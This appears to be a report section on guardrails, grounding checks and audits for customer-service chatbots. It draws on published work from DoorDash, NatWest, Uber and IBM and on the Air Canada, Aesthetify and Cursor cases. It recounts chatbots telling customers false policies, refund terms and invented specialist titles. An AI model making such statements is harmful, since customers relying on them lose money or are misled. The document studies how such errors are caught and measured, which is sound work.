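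*Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) compares simulated and live conversations about order status. The escalation rate was 46% in 302 simulated conversations and 44% in 175 live ones. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by as much as 11 percentage points. Even identical rates would not show that the simulator reproduces the assistant's false statements, because escalation does not measure hallucination.

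In two of their sample conversations, the assistant's reply is accurate but the customer is still served badly. In one, about missing food, the judge passes the assistant on hallucination but fails it on following policy. In the other, a simulated customer whose order never arrived asks for an $18 refund to the original payment method. The assistant issues credits instead, correctly says so, and then says it cannot change them into a refund. A grounding check would pass that statement about the credits because they are real, so only a check on the payment tool could have prevented the mistake.

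DoorDash has also used the two-tier pattern to moderate messages that people write. InfoQ (2026) reports that a small model clears most of them in under 300 milliseconds and that an LLM scores the rest in up to three seconds.

### NatWest's fraud agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with a narrower job at the British bank NatWest. The agent questions customers about a suspicious payment, classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, and routes it to a specialist team. It has fewer chances to invent advice than an assistant that explains a returns policy. A second agent checks for signs that the customer needs to speak to a person, such as vulnerability.

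Atreya and colleagues tested the output checks on customer messages paired with "good" and "bad" replies. The checks identified hallucinated content with an accuracy above 95%, but that figure combines missed bad replies with blocked good ones. If half the test replies were bad, 95% accuracy could mean that the checks missed one bad reply in ten and blocked no good ones, or that they caught every bad reply and blocked one good reply in ten. At those rates, on 10,000 live replies of which 2% were bad, the checks would block no good replies in the first case and 980 in the second. The team does not report the size of the test set, the share of bad replies in it, or a live false-block rate.

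The team describes the agent as deployed, but the reported results come from tests. Most of these tests used simulated customers built from about 3,000 phone transcripts and case records. With simulated customers, the agent classified cases 20.0% to 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone-menu system, depending on the model. When the bank's own experts talked to the agent, the gain was 16.0%, so simulated customers may be easier to classify than real people. The handoff agent had precision and recall above 90%, but the team measured this with a set of trigger phrases, and a distressed customer may not use any of them.

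NatWest also compared an LLM judge's yes-or-no ratings with those of its experts. The ratings matched 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as compliance and factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Random answers would match half the time, so a bank that relied on this judge to monitor live conversations would learn little about how its customers felt.

### Uber's Persona Guardrail

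*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the checks that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. Each agent has a written list of what it may do and say. A small model compares every user message, and later every reply, with this list and outputs a single token to allow or block it.

On the team's benchmark of user messages and agent replies, a model given only a general description of the agent caught 57.3% of out-of-scope cases. Given a refined list of permitted purposes, it caught 93.5%, and false blocks stayed just below 4%. Given only a list of forbidden purposes, it caught 14.5%, because such a list cannot cover every subject an agent should avoid. Adding the forbidden list to the permitted one raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

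This guardrail checks whether a reply falls within the agent's job, and does not compare it with source documents. In the benchmark, a "hallucination" is a reply outside that job, such as a poem or code from a travel-booking agent. ACME's false promise of a 60-day return window is about returns, so it would probably pass.

When Pal and colleagues raised the load on one accelerator from 5 to 50 requests a second, the guardrail's median time per check stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within about 61. The slowest 1% took more than 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and more than 104 at the heaviest, just over the team's target of 100. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application, and each exchange needs two checks, one on the user's message and one on the reply.

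The model is fast in large part because it writes only one token and about 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions, which the server processes once and reuses. A grounding check cannot save as much time this way, because the source text changes with every question. An even smaller model would not have helped. In a test on user messages, the quickest candidate was 14 milliseconds faster at the median than the model Uber chose, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages, compared with 99% to 100% for the chosen model.

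Uber also limits each check to 4,096 tokens of input. About 2.1% of live traffic exceeds this limit, and the server rejects it without running the model. Pal and colleagues do not explain what the user then receives. If these rejections block the conversation and most of the rejected traffic is legitimate, they alone would push the false-block rate above the rate of under 1% that Uber reports.

Pal and colleagues warn that block rates are not error rates. A guardrail that stops 650 of 10,000 replies may be right to stop 160 of them, as in the earlier example, or none. To estimate real error rates, Uber has a stronger model judge samples of live traffic without knowing what the guardrail decided. Independent adjudication then covers the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

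Uber reports a live false-allow rate below 2% alongside the false-block rate, but gives no sample sizes. It is also unclear how the live false-allow rate is defined. In the benchmark, it is the share of bad cases that the guardrail lets through. If the live rate uses the same definition, the guardrail catches more than 98% of bad cases. If it is instead a share of all traffic, an assistant with no guardrail would also have a rate below 2% whenever fewer than 2% of cases were bad.

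### Flagged claims in IBM's system

The IBM paper *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (Bokkasam and D, 2026) describes a RAG design that runs entirely on IBM's own servers, so that a bank's data never leaves them. Its grounding check compares each claim with the retrieved passages. In the team's testing, the check flagged about 12% to 15% of the claims made by Granite 8B, a small IBM model, though a flagged claim is not necessarily an error.

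Bokkasam and D call this consistent with published hallucination rates. They report no human labels, so the percentage has the same weakness as Vectara's hallucination rates. In the Leiden repair experiment, about 60% of the claims that the verifier flagged were actually supported. If the same were true here, only 5% to 6% of the claims would be both flagged and unsupported.

The share of replies affected would be much higher than the share of claims flagged. If flags fall on claims independently, 47% to 56% of replies with five claims would contain at least one flagged claim. A company using the design can delete flagged claims silently, label them as not verified or send them to a reviewer. If it chose review, the reviewer would receive about half of the five-claim replies.

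The design also streams text to the user while the model is still generating it, although its checks are supposed to run before the user sees the reply. Bokkasam and D do not explain how it does both. Their response time of under two seconds is an estimate based on the hardware and IBM's guidance, so it does not show whether the design can do both.

### Training the model instead

A company can also train the model to write fewer bad replies. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* for an assistant that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, such as when a bonus will arrive.

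Training the assistant on human operators' replies, the obvious source, would have taught it to state facts it could not verify, because operators could see customer records that the assistant could not. When a checking agent compared 8,680 factual claims from these replies with the assistant's documents and tools, it found full support for only 74.8%.

The team therefore used the operators' replies only as a partial guide. For each past conversation, the model wrote eight replies, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The core of the score is

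*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*),

where *p* measures how well the evidence retrieved for the reply supports its claims, and *c* measures how much of the operator's verified content it covers. The full score adds a bonus for consulting the right documents and reduces the total for breaking rules or writing at excessive length.

If support (*p*) is 0.8 and coverage (*c*) is 0.5, the reply scores 0.52. If removing an unsupported claim raises *p* to 1, the score rises to 0.65. A fully grounded reply that covers none of the operator's content scores only 0.3, so the model gains little from vague answers. The reward needed both support and coverage. When the team rewarded coverage alone, a judge flagged 76.7% of the answers for hallucination or rule-breaking. When they rewarded support alone, the judge flagged only 24.8%, but the model met the customer's need in only 61.8% of cases.

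Before answering, the assistant's model writes a draft, criticises it against the evidence and the rules, and then writes the final version. Stoianov and colleagues describe no separate output guardrail. Ordinary software checks the format of tool calls and results, but not whether the answer is true. When the team tested self-criticism on GPT-5.5, it lowered the rate of flagged answers only from 17.5% to 15.8%.

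In an eight-day randomised trial, the new assistant handled half of about 35,000 conversations and the old rule-based bot handled the rest. Experts reviewed 747 interactions and found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's and 9.3% of the new assistant's. The table lists the types of error.

| Error | Rule-based bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Action unrelated to the customer's needs | 17.1% | 1.5% |
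| Question unrelated to the customer's needs | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to the customer's needs | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Failure to respond to a customer's frustration or anger | 2.1% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer irrelevant actions. The old bot sorted messages into fixed branches, so it often did the wrong thing but had little chance to invent facts. Irrelevant advice became slightly more common, though the difference could be due to chance. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The trial is good evidence that the new assistant served customers better. But it compared two complete systems with different models, tools and documents, so it cannot show how much the claim-level reward contributed, or whether an output guardrail would have done as well.

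An earlier nine-day trial isolates the effect of the training better because it compared two versions of the same model, one trained on the claim-level reward and the other on examples written by GPT-5.5. Experts reviewed 800 conversations for each version and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the reward-trained version's answers and 5.0% of the other's. A guardrail on the weaker version would have to catch 88% of the answers with unsupported claims to match the reward-trained version, and it would probably also block some good answers.

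The reward-trained version met the customer's need less often in offline tests, at 71.5% compared with 80.4%. Still, the live trial supports starting with training when a company controls its model. Training also reduces what a guardrail can add later. With bad replies down to 0.6%, if a check caught 80% of them and wrongly stopped 5% of good replies, fewer than one in ten of the replies it stopped would be bad.

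In the first 25 days after launch, reviewers recorded an error in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12.07%), compared with 9.3% in the trial. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the customers and the samples may differ. The trial's sample was also small enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

### What the company reports leave out

Four counts would be enough to judge a guardrail: the good and bad replies it stops, and the good and bad replies it releases. DoorDash, NatWest, Uber and IBM publish none of these for live traffic. The figures they do publish are not comparable, because DoorDash gives percentage reductions, NatWest gives accuracy on a test set, Uber gives upper limits on two error rates, and IBM gives a share of flagged claims.

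Even the percentage by which errors fall depends on which judge counts them. Stoianov and colleagues had four LLM judges assess the same answers from the two versions they trained.

| Judge | Trained on examples | Trained on claim-level reward | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% | 67% |

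All four judges preferred the same version, but the measured improvement varied by a factor of nearly two depending on the judge. Without knowing how DoorDash counted, we cannot tell whether another method would have given 70% instead of 90%.

*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) gives no figures for delay, fallback or human review, because the team lacked records of individual requests. It lists what such records should contain, including timestamps, the reason for each guardrail failure, the reviewer's action and the eventual outcome. A company using an output guardrail also has to keep the blocked drafts, because chat transcripts contain only what customers received and so don't show reviewers the replies the guardrail blocked by mistake.

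Small test sets are another limit. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail for an email assistant on 29 labelled cases and explicitly makes no claim about performance in production. If about half of those cases were ones the guardrail should catch, one more miss would lower measured recall by about seven percentage points.

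### Auditing released and blocked replies

A company can get all four counts by drawing random samples of both stopped and released replies and having reviewers label them without knowing which were stopped.

Stopped replies are easier to check than delivered ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, a random sample of 300 of the 650 stopped replies would give an estimate of precision within about five percentage points of the true 25%. Support agents can also check replies as part of their normal work. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that, at handoff, shows the human agent the assistant's attempted reply beside the evidence, so the agent can label what went wrong while helping the customer.

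Reviewers have to read far more of the released replies. Only 40 of the 9,350 contain violations, so a sample of 300 would probably include one or two. If reviewers found one, the guardrail could have missed anywhere from 1 to about 170 violations, and its recall could be anywhere from 48% to almost 100%. A sample of 5,000 would narrow the recall range to roughly 73% to 87%.

A company can save effort by sampling risky subjects more heavily and then correcting for it:

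missed violations ≈ sum over subjects of (released replies × share bad in the sample).

Suppose 1,000 of the released replies concern refunds. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 15 bad, so they estimate 30 in all. They also read 835 of the other 8,350 and find one bad, so they estimate 10. The total of 40 is correct, and they read 1,335 replies instead of 5,000. The estimate for the other subjects is still rough because it is based on one bad reply.

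Reviewers also make mistakes. Stoianov and colleagues mixed conversations from the different versions, hid which version each came from, and counted an error only when at least three of five reviewers chose the same category. But in a separate set of 1,025 labelled answers, the team found that reviewers had flagged 139 because the labelling software had corrupted the currency symbols. An audit should therefore recheck a sample of its labels.

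### Observe-only trials

In an observe-only trial, the guardrail logs the replies it would block but still lets them through, so the company can count false blocks without withholding good replies from customers. Uber runs each new policy this way before enforcing it on a limited share of traffic, and DoorDash launched its moderation of voice calls in the same mode. However, customers also receive the replies that the guardrail flags correctly, so a company may not want to run such a trial if those replies could be dangerous.

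Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports an unusually careful trial, though it covered only one person's system and the check read messages after delivery. Wu set the rules for turning on enforcement before looking at the results. The first live run exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu corrected, and the next 26 days were clean. Enforcement then ran for 12 days without a flag. Wu reports precision for this period as undefined because there were no flags to judge right or wrong.

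A guardrail that flags nothing may also be broken. During development, Wu's enforcement mode did nothing, and nobody noticed at first. To rule this out, a company can regularly send known bad replies through its guardrail, but this only tests for mistakes the company already knows about. In an offline test, Wu's automatic rules caught all six known failures but none of the four new kinds.

### Randomised comparisons

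An observe-only trial cannot measure how customers respond to a block, a rewrite or a handoff. To measure that, a company has to randomly assign customers to the same assistant with or without the guardrail. Like Stoianov and colleagues, it should assign customers rather than single replies, because one blocked answer can change the rest of the conversation.

If 2% of replies are bad without the guardrail and 0.4% with it, reviewers would need to label roughly 700 randomly chosen delivered replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference in rare, severe violations would take many more. The company should also compare the two groups' handoffs, repeat contacts, complaints and refunds over the following weeks. Satisfaction surveys can't replace these measures because they come too early, and in the referral trial only about one conversation in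 ten had a rating.

A bank may be unwilling to remove its guardrail for half its customers. It could compare two thresholds instead, or leave out questions where a bad answer would do serious harm.

A company could compare training with guardrails by randomly assigning each customer to the old or new model, with or without a guardrail. This would show how many errors each measure prevents, and whether a guardrail still prevents enough errors after training to justify its false blocks. None of these companies has reported such an experiment.

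## Failures that reached customers, and what courts and regulators expect

A Canadian tribunal and a German court have each held a company responsible for false statements by its website chatbot. Regulators in the United States and Britain apply their existing rules to chatbots, and New York City has proposed new ones. None of these authorities requires an automated check before a reply goes out. Such a check lowers a company's liability mainly by stopping false replies, because it offers only a limited defence for those that reach customers.

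### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

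Moffatt booked two one-way flights for 1,640.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. They had also phoned the airline on the day of the chat, and an employee had estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that this employee mentioned the rule on late requests, so the call did not correct the error. In February 2023, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

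Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

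Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The award was $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (Two addition errors in the decision make the damages $20 lower than its own figures imply.)

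Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers described it only as an automated system that responds to a user's input. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have written the chatbot's answer in advance. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless treats the case as an example of AI inventing a policy.

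If so, the airline could have compared each stored answer with its policies once, before launch, and would have needed no live guardrail. If a language model wrote the reply, a grounding check could have caught the contradiction if it used the bereavement page as its source. The reply linked to that page, so a check that compared replies with the pages they link to might have been enough. But if the check had used an outdated help article with the same error, the reply would have passed.

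A logic-based check would also have needed a clearer rule. The page excluded requests made after travel "has been completed", and Moffatt applied a day before the return flight. The airline would have had to decide whether each flight counted separately, a question Rivers did not address.

### A chatbot that invented medical titles

The German case concerns Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments. On April 3, 2025, a user asked its chatbot whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. Every reply ended with an offer to book an appointment.

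Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued Aesthetify, has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of May 12, 2026. According to Aesthetify, its chatbot had learned only from the company's own material, such as website texts and answers to common questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. However, the website had at some point described other doctors at the practice as specialists, so the chatbot may have applied that title to the directors.

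When the association sent a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it revised. The new version was instructed to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally, and a filter suppressed the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor) in its replies. The filter was an output guardrail, but the company added it only after the false replies had gone out.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its replies were not the company's own acts. The judges disagreed, saying the company clearly controlled the chatbot because it had easily stopped the false statements once it tried. Under German unfair competition law, the company had therefore made the misleading statements itself, whether or not it had been careful.

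The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the law had required a breach of a duty of care. People considering cosmetic surgery were likely to ask about a doctor's qualifications, and the company should have foreseen that the chatbot might invent an answer. The fix was easy, so the company should have made it before launch. The judges did not decide whether the same would apply if a user had provoked the error with a leading question.

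The court also rejected Aesthetify's argument that customers know AI makes mistakes, finding that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers. It banned the three statements, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered the company to pay €260 for the warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 and could be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

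The keyword filter would have missed all three false replies if it searched only for the singular "Facharzt", because they used the plural "Fachärzte", which has an umlaut. The revised chatbot apparently no longer makes these claims, so either the filter covers the plural or the instruction to the model prevents them. Such a filter would also block a true statement that another doctor at the practice is a specialist, and it would miss a false one that used different words, such as "qualified plastic surgeons".

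A grounding check could separate the true claims from the false ones if it had each doctor's profile as its source and connected the title with the right person. A check that measured only shared words or similar meaning might pass the false replies, because the website used nearly the same title for someone else.

Two weeks later, another German court reached a similar conclusion about search engines. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court held that AI-generated overviews are the search engine operator's own content, and that the operator is directly liable if an overview contains false statements about companies. A grounding check could catch a claim that none of the underlying web pages supports, but not an error copied from one of them.

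### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, began logging users out when they switched between devices. Fortune reported that users who contacted support received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist. eWeek quotes the email as calling "one device per subscription" a core security feature.

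Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell denied on Reddit that the policy existed. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he apologised and blamed an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed sessions. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* records that some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

A strict grounding check against Cursor's terms and help pages should have flagged the reply, because those pages could not have supported a policy that did not exist. A check that blocked only contradictions might have released it. Companies rarely write down restrictions they do not impose, so the help pages may never have said that customers could use several devices. Amazon's logic-based check would probably have labeled the claim SATISFIABLE, since no rule confirmed or contradicted it, so blocking only INVALID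 replies would have allowed it through.

Blocking the reply would not have told customers why they were being logged out. To explain the bug, the assistant would have needed reports from Cursor's engineers. Until the engineers found the cause, the best reply was that the company did not yet know and that a person would investigate. Because customers do not expect an email within seconds, Cursor could have used a slow check or had a person read every reply about account restrictions.

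### What financial regulators ask for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the United States. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) explains that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses AI to write chatbot messages for investors should supervise those messages and retain them and the chat sessions as the law requires.

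FINRA also suggests ways to monitor a system in use, such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version wrote each output, and having people regularly check for errors and bias. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this is much more specific than the previous year's guidance, but FINRA still presents these as steps to consider. FINRA mentions guardrails as one possible way to restrict what AI agents do. The stored outputs would have to include blocked drafts to support an audit of a guardrail.

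FINRA explains in its FAQ on public communications that chatbot messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on who receives them and how many people do. Firms need written procedures for reviewing correspondence, but they do not have to review every message before its first use. A reply written for one customer most resembles correspondence, so a broker could generally review such replies after delivery. Retail communications that promote a product can require advance approval from a registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, and an automated check would not replace that approval.

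The standard is stricter if the chatbot recommends an investment to a retail customer, because the firm must act in the customer's best interest. FINRA's report states that disclosure alone cannot satisfy this duty. A guardrail that only adds a disclaimer would therefore not be enough.

FINRA's examiners have also criticised firms for reviewing too small a sample of their electronic communications, and for not reviewing messages in other languages they do business in. A broker could not use Amazon's English-only logic check for conversations in Spanish.

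Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no separate rules for AI and does not intend to introduce any. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the FCA relies on existing duties. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named managers accountable for parts of the business.

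In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how the consumer protection rules apply and how much assurance senior managers need about AI. In May, the FCA invited firms to submit examples of good and poor practice. As of June, it planned to publish guidance based on those examples later in 2026. Ropes & Gray expect this guidance to influence what supervisors ask, even though it will not be binding.

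Some firms have held off using third-party AI tools because they are unsure who is responsible for automated decisions that affect customers. Ropes & Gray advises firms to keep evidence that their controls work, such as test results and records of what they fixed. For a guardrail, the most useful evidence would be counts of missed violations and false blocks, which companies' public reports leave out.

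### New York City's proposal

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. Businesses would have to disclose that a system is automated and let customers talk to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). If the chatbot could not help, the business would have to connect the customer to a person quickly (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). The proposal also covers older phone menus (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*).

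According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a business that promised customer service but answered with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information" could be guilty of a deceptive trade practice. Fines would start at $525 for a first violation and rise to $3,500 for repeat offenders, and the business would also have to compensate the customers it harmed.

The proposal therefore concerns both missed violations and false blocks. A false promise of a refund is erroneous, and a fixed message such as "I can't help with that" may be unresponsive. A company that replaced every stopped reply with a fixed message could receive complaints about both kinds of error.

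Handing the customer to a person would fit the proposed rules better. The city would presume a business was breaking them if it offered no way to reach a person, although the business could try to prove otherwise. A single step, such as pressing 0, would have to put the customer in line to speak to someone. If nobody was available, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback within a stated time.

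Businesses would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure would reveal some bad answers, because customers often come back when the first answer does not work, but it would miss errors that take longer to surface. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, so a similar complaint would fall outside the 72 hours.

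### Whether a guardrail reduces liability

A guardrail that stops a false reply prevents the harm and any legal claim that might follow. If a false reply gets through, having a guardrail helps the company's defence only if the law considers how much care the company took.

In a negligence case like Moffatt's, a company can argue that it took reasonable care. Evidence of a well-tested check would support this argument, and Air Canada offered nothing comparable. But Rivers found the airline careless without learning how the chatbot worked, so a conflict between a chatbot and the company's own policy page may be hard to excuse. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may effectively be moving towards strict liability, meaning that a company is liable however careful it was. That describes the main reasoning in the German judgment well, but it fits the Canadian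 decision less closely because Moffatt still had to prove negligence.

Even in Germany, care could matter when a court decides whether to fine a company. The Hamm court threatened Aesthetify with fines only for culpable breaches of its order, so the company might escape a fine if a carefully tested filter failed in a way nobody could have expected. It would have gained nothing by avoiding guardrails, because the judges inferred its control of the chatbot from how easily it could add one.

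DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others were partly at fault. A guardrail's records could help the company if test results show that it took a known risk seriously, or help the plaintiff if months of logs from a detect-only mode show that the company knew about false refund promises and kept sending them.

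According to Brinsa, New York's proposal would prevent a business from using its reliance on any technology, not just chatbots, as a defence against any violation that the department enforces. A broker could present a guardrail as part of the reasonably designed supervision that FINRA requires, but the content of each message would still have to comply.

Of these authorities, the Hamm court came closest to requiring a check before delivery when it said Aesthetify should have prevented the false titles before launch. The judges did not prescribe a method. A better instruction to the model, a filter on its replies or a fixed answer to questions about qualifications could each have met that standard if it worked.

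### What case reports leave out

Case reports show that these failures can happen and who has to pay for them, but not how often they happen. If one false statement in 1,000 led to a ruling or a news story, three known cases would suggest about 3,000 false statements. If one in a million did, the same three cases would suggest 3 million. Nobody has measured this share, and the cases don't show how many conversations the chatbots handled correctly.

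The cases also depend on unusual persistence or resources. Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and pursued a claim for $880 without a lawyer. If Moffatt had accepted Air Canada's $200 coupon, there would probably be no decision to cite. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences on public forums. In Germany, a consumer association could sue without finding a patient who had lost money. A shopper who misses out on a £40 refund will rarely do any of these things.

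Court records could include some of the violations a guardrail misses, but would contain almost nothing about the replies it blocks. Blocking a bad reply leads to no court case, and blocking a good one by mistake seldom does, because a customer who receives a refusal has no broken promise to quote. A company that learned about chatbots only from lawsuits would therefore tend to make its guardrail too strict.

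For the same reason, the award in Moffatt is a poor estimate of the average cost of a false reply. If every false reply cost $812 and blocking a correct reply cost $4, a company should block any reply with more than a 0.5% chance of being false. If only one false reply in 100 led to such an award and the others cost nothing, the average cost would be about $8, and the threshold would rise to 33%. To choose between these thresholds, a company would have to track complaints, refunds and lost customers among the people who received false replies.
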